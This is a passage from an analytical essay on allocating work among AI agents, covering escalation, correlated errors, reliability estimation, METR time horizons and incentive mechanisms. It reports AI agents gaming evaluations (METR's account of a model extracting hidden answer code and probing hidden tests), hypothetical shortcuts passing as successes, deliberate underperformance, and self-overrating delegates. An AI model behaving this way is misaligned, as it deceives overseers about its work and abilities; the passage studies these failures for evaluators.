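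Escalation can be worthwhile below the threshold because it saves money. With d = 0.6, A receives only 30% of the hard tasks. If B costs a tenth as much as A and the check is free, escalation costs 40% as much as sending every hard task to A. The principal loses 0.06 successes per task and saves 60% of A's price, which is worthwhile if A costs more than a tenth of the value of a successful task.

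Escalation is less attractive if undetected failures are especially harmful. Suppose the principal applies the same check, with d = 0.6, to A's work too. If A does the hard tasks directly, 8% of them end as silent failures, which the principal takes for successes. Under escalation, 22.4% do. Even at d = 0.75, where the two methods succeed equally often, 14.4% of hard tasks end as silent failures under escalation, compared with 5% when A does them directly.

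An attempt can also do damage before anyone checks it. Trying a weaker agent first therefore suits only work that the principal can inspect before it takes effect, such as a draft email.

So far the tasks have all been hard. If the principal cannot tell the 10 routine tasks from the 10 hard ones, dividing them at random between the agents produces 16.15 successes on average. Suppose instead that B's operator can run enough copies to try all 20. With d = 0.6, A then makes only 3.3 attempts on average, and the expected total rises to 17.19, close to the 17.5 expected if the principal knew each task's difficulty.

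This gain depends on B's extra capacity. If each agent can make only 10 attempts, each retry of a failed task leaves another task untried. A succeeds on about 82% of B's failures, which are mostly hard tasks, but on 89% of tasks picked at random, so under this limit A should work on new tasks instead of retrying B's failures.

### When agents fail on the same tasks

These figures are based on the assumption that B's failure gives no information about whether A will fail. That would be unusual, because some hard tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the tasks are moderately hard and half are very hard. A succeeds on 95% of the moderately hard tasks and 65% of the very hard ones, while B succeeds on 80% and 20%. On average, A still succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%. But most of B's failures are very hard tasks, so A succeeds on only 71% of them. The check has to catch 84.5% of B's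 failures before escalation beats sending every task to A.

A correlation coefficient summarises this effect. Record each attempt as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let ρ be the correlation between A's record and B's. On hard tasks, both agents fail with probability

0.5 × 0.2 + ρ√(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.1 + 0.2ρ.

Escalation then succeeds with probability 0.5 + (0.4 − 0.2ρ)d, so it beats A alone only if

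d > 0.3 / (0.4 − 0.2ρ).

| Correlation ρ | A's success rate on B's failures | Detection rate needed to beat A alone | Success if d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 86% | 71% |
| 0.40 | 64% | 94% | 69% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 100% | 68% |

At ρ = 0.5, the highest value possible with these success rates, A can do every hard task that B can. Even with a perfect check, trying B first would then be no more accurate than using A alone, so the only reason to do it would be to save money or A's time.

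Correlations in this range are common among real models. Chen's average correlations between pairs of models were 0.25 on graduate-level science questions, 0.27 on programming problems, 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, 0.46 on the mixed questions and 0.53 on mathematics. These averages cover pairs with many different success rates, so the exact threshold for a particular pair can't be calculated from them. But they suggest that assuming independence is optimistic, and a principal who assumes it will set too low a standard for the check.

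Choosing a model from a different provider helps only a little. On the mixed questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Shared mistakes can defeat the check

Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company and size.

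*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results on narrower material. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

This affects any check that compares one model's answer with another's. Suppose the principal escalates a hard task whenever B disagrees with a second cheap model, C, which also succeeds half the time. If their failures are independent, both fail on a quarter of the tasks. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those tasks, as on Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard, the comparison misses 30% of B's failures and d is 0.70. If their failures instead have a correlation of 0.4, d falls to 0.58. The comparison also raises many false alarms, because C is often wrong when B is right.

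Using a stronger model as the judge has a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. If A judges B's answers, escalating these errors to A would not help, since A would repeat them, but they still reach the principal as silent failures.

Asking one model several times provides even less independent evidence than asking different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on numerical estimation questions had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. With a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 models gives about as much information as averaging 1.65 independent ones. The study lists shared training text, features of the questions and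 mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. Mistakes in the key are not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only 5.3%. Chen's check for nano still worked well with five repeated answers because disagreement among them revealed when nano was unsure, but it could not reveal a mistake that nano made every time.

A check is more useful if it works differently from the agent or from other checks. Two checks that each catch 60% of failures together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they miss the same failures. *Theoria* (2026) compared a checker that examines a solution as a series of rewriting steps with two judges that assess the whole solution. Depending on the pair of checkers, both erred on only 14–36% of the problems on which at least one erred. Accepting a solution only when the step-by-step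 checker and one judge agreed raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct by 4 to 5 percentage points, to 95–96%. But the pair accepted only 42–47% of solutions, so a cascade with this rule would send most tasks to the strong agent. The evidence is also thin, because only 15 problems produced any errors.

Running a program checks it in a different way from asking another model to read the code. Human review differs even more, although reviewers may become less careful when most of the work they check is good.

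### Adding more agents

A principal might respond to shared failures by adding a third or fourth agent to the cascade. Chen points out that the success rate of any router, vote or cascade that returns one agent's answer cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of tasks on which every agent fails. Success rates and pairwise correlations determine β for two agents, but not for three or more. For example, if three agents each fail half the time and every pair fails independently, all three might never fail together, or they might do so on a quarter of the tasks.

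Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of AI models. On difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 7.9%. These estimates are based on only 17 and 5 such problems, so the exact rates are uncertain.

For every multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same 10. Lucky guesses had presumably hidden some of these shared failures. An agent that has to write a patch has no options to guess from, so multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often another agent will succeed where the first one failed.

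The limit of 1 − β applies only when some agent could have given the final answer alone. *The Turing Valley* also considers agents that can combine their knowledge to solve problems that neither could solve separately. For example, B might find the cause of a bug but fail to fix it, and A might know the fix but not have found the cause. To benefit from this, the principal has to give A B's partial work. That could also pass on B's mistake, so the principal should compare A's results with and without B's notes before sharing them routinely.

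## Estimating reliability when agents get different tasks

So far the principal has known how often each agent succeeds. In practice it has to estimate this from past work, and a good allocation makes the agents' overall success rates misleading. In the running example, A gets the ten hard tasks and succeeds at 80% of them, while B gets the ten routine tasks and succeeds at 95%. B's record looks better, although A is better at both kinds of task.

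If the principal acts on that conclusion and gives B the hard tasks, expected successes fall from 17.5 to 14.8. In the next batch, A's recorded success rate is 98% and B's is 50%, so the principal switches back. If it always goes by the latest batch, it alternates between the best and worst allocations and averages 16.15 successes, the same as if it divided the tasks at random. Using cumulative records helps only somewhat. The principal then switches whenever one agent's total falls behind the other's, and in the long run it uses the wrong allocation for about 24% of batches and averages 16.9 successes.

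### Why separate records are not enough

The agents' results differ partly because somebody gave them different tasks, which is a selection effect. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task doesn't solve this, because A has no record on routine tasks and B has none on hard ones. The principal needs to know how much better A does than B on each kind, but for each it has results from only one agent.

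Selection can also bias estimates within a single kind of task. In the earlier escalation example with moderately hard and very hard tasks, A succeeded at only 71% of the hard tasks that B had failed. A principal who took that as A's success rate on all hard tasks would underrate A.

AI companies' own records have this problem too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which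 tasks researchers chose to delegate.

Changes in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the measured success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing software for running models. With equal numbers of each, the combined rate is 52%. If researchers delegated four monitoring tasks for every software task, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved. The bias can also lower the rate, since researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder work.

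### Estimating ability and difficulty together

One remedy is a statistical model that estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulty at the same time. An early relative of these models dealt with doctors who had classified the same patients when nobody knew the right classification. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the doctors' error rates and the right answers together. In outline, the method works as follows:

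1. Take the majority answer for each patient as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each doctor's answers with that guess to estimate how often the doctor makes each kind of mistake.
3. Guess the truth again, with more weight on the doctors who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

When yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer, a doctor who is right with probability p in either case gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). A doctor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% doctor outweighs five 60% doctors.

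A principal can use this method to estimate AI agents' reliability without an answer key. But the method assumes that agents make mistakes independently, and Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer. The method would then treat the shared mistake as correct and lower the reliability estimate of the one agent that was right. It also doesn't adjust for some questions being harder than others.

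Whitehill and colleagues (2009) added difficulty in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. In their model, GLAD, a person or program that labels images is right with probability

1/(1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the labeller's ability and β is how easy the image is. As β approaches zero, everybody's chance approaches 50%. This suits yes-or-no judgments, where a coin toss gets half the answers right, but it can't represent the running example. B's 50% on hard tasks would require αβ = 0. Either B has no ability at all and also gets 50% on routine tasks, or hard tasks reduce everybody to 50%, including A.

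Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, is more flexible. In a common version, an agent with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The number a measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. If a is 1 for every task, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^θ/e^b, so the ratio of two agents' odds is the same on every task.

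Under the best allocation, A's odds of success are 4 to 1 on hard tasks and B's are 19 to 1 on routine ones. B may be the better agent, or the routine tasks may just be easier, and these results fit both explanations equally well. To separate the two, the principal needs some tasks that both agents have attempted. If A succeeds at 90% of a shared set of medium tasks and B at 75%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so A's are three times as high. If that ratio also holds on hard and routine tasks, B's odds on hard tasks are 4 to 3, or 57%, and A's odds on routine tasks are 57 to 1, or 98%.

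B's true rate on hard tasks is 50%, so the estimate is too high. A's advantage in this example grows with difficulty, which the simplest model rules out. The decision is still right, because A's estimated lead is larger on hard tasks (23 percentage points) than on routine ones (3 points).

Song and colleagues (2025) use the same theory to choose among language models in *IRT-Router*, which estimates each model's ability and each query's difficulty. A router's developers can avoid the selection problem in training by having every model answer every question. The problem returns once the router is in use, because the principal then sees only the chosen agent's result.

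A single number for each agent's ability also can't represent cases where one agent is better in some settings and worse in others. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports such a case on ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a software environment named Pi and worse in Claude Code. A principal should therefore keep a record for each combination of model and software, and start a new one when either changes.

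### Assigning some tasks at random

Random assignment can provide the missing comparisons without a model of difficulty. Suppose that in each batch of 20 tasks, the principal picks one of A's hard tasks and one of B's routine tasks at random and swaps them. The trial then includes a tenth of the tasks. Each swap reduces successes by 0.27 on average, about 1.5% of the batch's output.

After 25 batches, B has attempted 25 hard tasks and A has attempted 25 routine ones. This is enough to estimate B's success rate on hard tasks with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the principal already has long records of A on hard tasks and B on routine ones, it can also estimate the benefit of the current allocation with a standard error of about 10 points. The true benefit is 27 points per swap. The trial loses 6.75 successes, as many as the wrong allocation would lose in two and a half batches.

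The principal has to randomly choose which tasks to swap. If it picks hard tasks that look manageable for B, B's record on them will overstate its reliability on hard tasks in general. The probability of a swap can vary between tasks, as long as the principal records it and corrects for it. For example, if it swaps 20% of small tasks and 5% of large ones, each swapped large task should count four times as much as a swapped small one. Baron and colleagues could compare Michigan's child protection investigators because the agency's rotation had already assigned cases almost at random.

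Some tasks are too dangerous to give to an agent with an unknown success rate. The principal can leave them out of the trial, but the estimates then apply only to the remaining tasks. The principal could also ask B how well B would do on the excluded tasks, which helps only if B knows and answers honestly.

### Learning while getting the work done

Assigning a fixed share of tasks at random still reduces output after the principal has learned what it needs. Adaptive methods experiment less as evidence accumulates. One of the oldest, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. For each agent and kind of task, the principal keeps a probability distribution over success rates, draws one value from each distribution, and assigns the next tasks as if those draws were the true rates. If there are limits on how many tasks each agent can take, the principal puts the draws into the linear programme from the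 discussion of matching.

If the principal started with no opinion about either agent, and A has since succeeded at 8 of 10 hard tasks and B at 3 of 6, B's draw is higher than A's about 12% of the time. B therefore still gets an occasional chance to show that its first results were unlucky. Once the records reach 40 of 50 and 15 of 30, the chance that B's draw is higher falls below 1%.

This works well if the success rates stay fixed, but AI agents change quickly. If a vendor replaces the model behind B, the principal may keep withholding hard tasks that B can now do because of its old failures. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled within seven months, which suggests that old results lose their value fast, even if selection explains part of the increase. The principal can give old results less weight or permanently assign a small share of tasks at random.

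Neither random nor adaptive assignment corrects a false score. If B takes a shortcut after every honest failure and 70% of the shortcuts pass unnoticed, its apparent success rate on hard tasks is 85%, compared with 80% for an honest A. B then appears to lead by five percentage points on hard tasks but only half a point on routine ones, so even a principal who runs a fair trial will give B the hard tasks. An agent might also score low on purpose to influence what work it gets.

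### METR's time horizon

A standard test avoids the selection problem by giving every agent the same tasks. The best-known example for long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

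METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating its success rate to the human time. The curve resembles an item response model, except that METR bases difficulty on human working time rather than on the agents' results.

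If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs, the agent's odds of success on such a curve are

(h/t)^s,

where s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, the figure that the commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives from METR's chart. Taking exactly 16 and 4 hours makes s equal to 1, so the odds halve each time the task doubles in length:

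| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% |

On this simplified curve, a principal who needs 99% reliability can delegate only tasks of up to ten minutes to an agent whose 50% horizon is 16 hours. If the true 50% horizon is longer and the 80% horizon is right, the curve is flatter and the limit is even shorter. The top row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

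Length is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. A GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A principal with recurring tasks of this length can therefore get a success rate well above 50% by learning which ones the agent can do and giving it only those. Retrying after a failure helps mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

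### How to score a cheat

METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard agent software. It counts a gain as cheating if it comes from a bug in the test environment or from a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

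| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR called none of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if the principal counts the cheated attempts as failures, 67% if the principal discards them and 80% if the principal counts them as successes. Discarding them brings back the selection effect, because agents tend to cheat when honest success is unlikely, so the discarded tasks are mostly hard ones. Discarding Sol's cheated attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

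Counting cheats as failures is right for a principal who wants tasks done as intended. But the result measures the agent's reliability under those test conditions, and may overestimate or underestimate its ability. Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the shortcut had been closed, which would make 11.3 hours too low. If METR missed any cheating, it counted as success, which would make the figure too high. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts in the agent's software can influence how often a model cheats, so a principal who gives different instructions may see a different rate.

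### From one kind of task to another

A few hard tasks are better evidence of which agent to trust with hard work than months of success on routine tasks. The principal needs about 300 routine tasks from each agent to distinguish A's 98% success rate from B's 95% by two standard errors. On hard tasks, where the rates are 80% and 50%, 18 from each are enough.

A good record on one kind of task should raise expectations for another kind more when the two abilities are more highly correlated across agents. A group of agents might average 95% on routine tasks, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 60% on hard tasks, with a standard deviation of 10. An agent with a true rate of 97% on routine tasks would then be one standard deviation above average. The best linear prediction of its rate on hard tasks would be 69% if the correlation is 0.9 and 63% if it is 0.3. The principal can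 estimate the correlation only from agents that have done both kinds of task.

Agents' success rates can differ greatly between tasks that sound alike. Infobae reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar gives 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Since researchers chose what to delegate, these gaps may partly reflect how hard the chosen tasks were. METR finds that time horizons have grown similarly across several fields but differ greatly in length, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

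Moving from a test to real work can reduce reliability too. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. He had already adjusted the OpenAI estimate for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

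Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's testers start without background, and Naam notes that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time. Correcting fully for that would still leave roughly fourfold and threefold gaps, large enough to matter to anyone who delegates based on a benchmark. The companies' staff also chose which tasks to delegate, so the remaining gaps do not isolate how much reliability drops outside the test.

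Agents can also produce correct results while behaving unsafely. In ShellBench, about 10% of attempts that generally produced the correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, UA.News reports. In a task involving laptop handover records, agents failed to recognise and conceal a confidential token for a bank upload in 18.6% of attempts. Astra, the highest-scoring model, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, so one success is limited evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task again. Roth and colleagues likewise found that a model's use of one kind of shortcut was a poor guide to its use of another.

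Trust may transfer least well from tasks that a program can check to tasks that need judgment. In November 2026, METR published results on tasks relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

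To correct for this, a principal has to pay experts to grade a random sample of the judgment work. A longer record of passed tests wouldn't help, because the tests don't measure the quality in doubt. With 18 graded pieces from each agent, the principal could detect a gap as large as the one between A and B on hard tasks, but detecting a gap of 10 percentage points would take nearly 200 from each.

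## Getting agents to reveal what they can do

Past results are little help with a new agent, a model that its vendor has just updated, or a kind of task that nobody has delegated before. The company that runs the agent may know more, because it has tested the agent and pays for its computation. The principal can ask the company, but the company has a reason to slant its answer if that answer affects who gets the work and on what terms.

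### What payment for success can reveal

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) starts with a single task worth 1 to the principal. Each agent privately knows the probability p that it will succeed if it tries, and the cost c of trying. The principal knows only which combinations of p and c are possible and how likely each one is. It asks each agent to report its p and c, gives the task to one of them or to nobody, and pays only for success. An agent that gets the task can still decide not to try, in which case it fails and earns nothing.

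If the payment for success is α, effort earns the agent αp on average and costs it c. Effort is therefore worthwhile when α is at least c/p, the lowest payment that motivates the agent. Suppose that A and B from the running example have these costs on one hard task:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success p | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cost of effort c | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest payment that motivates it, c/p | 0.25 | 0.20 |
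| Principal's profit with full information, p − c | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A is worth more than B, even though B is cheaper to motivate. A principal that knew these numbers would offer A 0.25 for success, pay 0.20 on average and keep 0.60. If it instead hired the agent with the lower ratio, it would keep only 0.40.

A principal that doesn't know the numbers can't just pay each agent what it claims to need. If A claimed a ratio of 0.50 and got the task on those terms, it would profit by 0.80 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.20. The principal has to design the rule so that an agent earns at least as much from an honest report as from any false one.

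Suppose that a certain report gives an agent the task with probability x and a success payment of α. Its expected gain is

x(αp − c) = p × x(α − c/p).

The agent's p multiplies its gain from every possible report, so the best report depends only on the ratio c/p. An agent with p = 0.80 and c = 0.20 would rank the reports in the same order as one with p = 0.40 and c = 0.10, although the first is twice as reliable.

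Bollini and colleagues prove that any rule that makes honesty worthwhile must give an agent the task at least as often when its ratio is low as when it is high. This severely limits what the principal can learn by asking. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to have A's numbers or B's. The principal would like to favour it if it has A's, but an agent with B's numbers would also claim to have A's, since it needs only 0.20 and would receive 0.25. The principal's best option with this agent is to offer 0.25 in either case, for an average profit of 0.4875.

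### The best rule for one task

The principal can still favour one agent over another if it has different expectations of them. Suppose it knows B's numbers and knows that A succeeds 80% of the time, but A's cost is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.32. A's ratio is then either 0.25 or 0.40. If A gets the task at either cost, the principal has to pay 0.40 per success in both cases, because a low-cost A would otherwise claim to be a high-cost one. The principal's average profit is then 0.48.

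The principal does better by giving the task to B whenever A reports the high cost. A low-cost A then gains nothing by exaggerating, so the principal can pay it 0.25. The principal keeps 0.60 half the time and 0.40 the other half, or 0.50 on average. With full information it would always use A and average 0.54, but here it uses the less valuable agent half the time to remove A's reason to exaggerate.

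The general rule computes a score for each agent's report, which economists call its virtual utility:

p(1 − v) − (v − v′) × S/μ.

Here v is the ratio c/p that the agent reports, v′ is the next lower ratio it might have had, and μ is the probability that the agent has the numbers it reports. S is the sum of the success probabilities of the agent's possible types with lower ratios, each weighted by the probability of that type. The first term is the profit from hiring the agent at its reported ratio. The second is the extra pay that the principal would then have to offer the same agent if its ratio were lower. A high-cost A scores 0.48 − 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.36, which is less than B's 0.40. The principal assigns the task to the agent with the highest positive score, or to no one if no score is positive.

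Sometimes the scores are out of order. For example, the new agent that might have A's or B's numbers scores 0.575 with A's and 0.40 with B's, although A's ratio is higher. If the principal followed these scores, the agent would sometimes get the task by reporting A's numbers but not by reporting B's, which would reward lying. The principal therefore replaces both scores with their average, 0.4875, and treats the two reports alike. This step, called ironing, comes from Roger Myerson's work on auctions.

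Private information can greatly reduce the principal's profit in this model. With N agents and K possible types of each, the best rule guarantees at least 1/(NK) of the full-information profit, or only a quarter for two agents with two types each. The principal can secure this much by choosing one agent and one payment in advance. The full-information profit is at most the sum of the contributions from the NK combinations of agent and type, so the largest contribution is at least 1/(NK) of that profit. Offering the agent in that combination a fixed payment just large enough to motivate the corresponding type earns at least that contribution.

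A much better guarantee is impossible. Bollini and colleagues construct a case in which the full-information profit is at least NK/8 times the profit from the best rule. With ten agents and eight types each, the principal would get at most a tenth of the full-information profit. An agent in this case is occasionally reliable but nearly always almost useless, and the gain from raising the payment enough to attract one more type is cancelled by the extra pay to the cheaper types. The principal will do better in most markets. In the example with A's uncertain cost, the principal keeps 93% of the full-information profit.

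### Why there may be no best rule for several tasks

With several tasks, an agent has a separate ratio for each, so the principal can no longer rank the agent's possible types from cheap to expensive. Bollini and colleagues show that a best rule may not exist.

Their example has two tasks and two agents, and each agent can take only one task. Each agent is a specialist with probability 99%. A specialist always succeeds at the first task, at a cost of 0.25, and can't do the second. Otherwise the agent is weak and succeeds at either task only 10% of the time, at a cost of 0.01 on the first and 0.20 on the second.

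The principal wants a specialist on the first task and has to offer 0.25 for success. A weak agent that claimed to be a specialist would gain 0.10 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015 on average. To keep it honest, the principal can offer any agent that admits to being weak a small chance of getting the second task, with a payment large enough to make that chance worth 0.015. This offer won't tempt specialists, because they can't do the second task.

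| Chance of getting the second task | Payment for success | Principal's average loss on the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 0.0250 |
| 1% | 17 | 0.0160 |
| 0.1% | 152 | 0.0151 |

Offering a smaller chance with a larger payment always costs the principal less, but if the chance is zero, the offer is worthless and weak agents lie again. The principal can therefore get ever closer to an upper limit on profit without reaching it.

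The lack of an optimal rule hardly matters by itself. The scheme raises profit from 0.743 to almost 0.750, and limiting payments restores an optimal rule. For a fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues also give an efficient way to compute a rule whose profit is as close to the unreachable limit as the principal likes. The size of the payment is more worrying. A principal that pays 152 for a task worth 1 needs an almost perfect measure of success, because such a large payment would make faking a success very attractive.

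Even ordinary payments have this problem if failures can pass as successes. In the model, an agent that makes no effort never gets paid. Suppose instead that a shortcut takes no effort and passes unnoticed with probability q. Honest work is then the better choice only if the payment is at least c/(p − q). If q = 0.30, A needs 0.40 and B needs 0.50, so A is now cheaper to motivate. If q = 0.70, A needs 2, twice what the task is worth, and no payment will make B work honestly. An agent that plans to use the shortcut will accept any payment, because it will make no effort.

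### When claims have no consequences

Many multi-agent AI systems let agents describe their own abilities, with no payment or penalty attached. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this with a software contract worth $180,000 a year. An AI orchestrator had to assign the contract review to one of three AI delegates: a legal reviewer, a commercial reviewer or a generalist. Only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed to judge the most important defect, a clause that let subcontractors handle data in any country.

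The delegates rated their own abilities, and the orchestrator chose mainly on that basis. Ten models each ran the whole system three times under each of eight conditions. In the baseline, the orchestrator passed over the legal reviewer in 23 of 30 runs. Across all conditions, it did so in 149 of 240 runs. The rate varied by model, from 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% for Mistral Large 3.

These choices made the reviews worse. The generalist was assigned 57% of them, although it scored 35% on the decisive clause and the legal reviewer scored 84%. Reviewers received half marks if they flagged the clause but didn't identify the conflict with company policy.

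Ma and colleagues also had each delegate review the contract alone, to compare its self-rating with its actual score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the commercial reviewer overrated itself by 0.15 on average, although its instructions gave it no particular reason to. The generalist had an incentive to win work and won most of the reviews, but not by exaggerating its overall ability, since its self-rating was accurate on average. The rating covered three defects together, so even when it is accurate on average, it can hide a weakness on the defect that matters most.

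| Condition | Runs that passed over the legal reviewer | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23 of 30 | |
| One round of competitive bidding | 18 of 30 | −16.7 points |
| Independently attested capabilities, in free text | 16 of 30 | −23.3 points |
| No time pressure on the orchestrator | 6 of 30 | −56.7 points |

In the bidding condition, delegates could revise their claims to compete for the job. The generalist's wording became more assertive in 12 of 30 runs and less assertive in 7, a split that chance could easily produce. The effect of bidding on misrouting is also uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a 40.0-point fall to a 3.3-point rise.

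Giving the orchestrator independently attested information about the delegates seems to have helped more, but it still passed over the legal reviewer in more than half the runs. Relaxing its deadline helped most. The orchestrator's baseline instructions made meeting the deadline its main performance measure, while the legal reviewer's instructions pushed it to quote several days. Much of the misrouting therefore came from the orchestrator's own incentives, and better information about agents does limited good when the orchestrator has a reason to ignore it. This is another case of the multitask problem, since speed was measured and the soundness of the review was not.

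Ma and colleagues used a single contract and designed the situation to make this failure likely, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in real companies. The experiment also doesn't test the kind of rule that Bollini and colleagues analyse, because a delegate lost nothing if it overstated its ability and then missed the defect.

### An auction with a penalty for failure

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, attach consequences to the claims. In a reverse auction, sellers compete for a buyer's job. Theirs has four steps:

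1. The buyer announces the task and its value V, and commits to a method of evaluating the result.
2. Each company estimates the probability g that the buyer will accept its model's answer and its cost c. Its bid amounts to a single score, Vg − c.
3. The company with the highest score gets the task, provided that its score is positive.
4. If the buyer accepts the answer, it pays V − H, where H is the second-highest score, or zero if no other score is positive. If it rejects the answer, the company owes the buyer H.

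With V = 1, A's honest score is 0.60 and B's is 0.40, so A gets the task. A receives 0.60 if it succeeds and pays 0.40 if it fails. On average, A receives 0.40, which leaves 0.20 for A after its costs and 0.40 for the buyer.

A's bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives if it does, so A gains nothing by exaggerating. If A bid below B, it would give up a profitable job. B wouldn't gain by exaggerating either. If B claimed a score of 0.65, it would win, but H would be 0.60 and B would lose 0.20 on average.

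The auction can select A because agents pay a penalty when they fail. Without the penalty, B could imitate a more reliable agent at no risk. An agent that fails more often pays it more often, so p affects its payoff separately from the ratio c/p. The winner also gains the full value of any improvement in its chance of acceptance, so it has less reason to switch to a cheaper model after winning. But it must accept losses on individual tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that each company deposit a reserve in advance, and they assume that companies with many tasks care only about their average profit.

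Even when the scores are honest, the buyer can't tell from them how reliable the winner is. Agent A could report a 90% chance of success and a cost of 0.30 instead of its true numbers and get the same score. The buyer can use the bids to choose an agent, but not to decide how carefully to check its work.

The auction is also worthwhile for the buyer only if agents compete. If A were the only bidder, H would be zero and A would receive the whole value of every success. A buyer that knew A's ratio could offer A 0.25 directly and keep 0.60. The auction maximises the total value to both sides, whereas the rule of Bollini and colleagues maximises the principal's profit.

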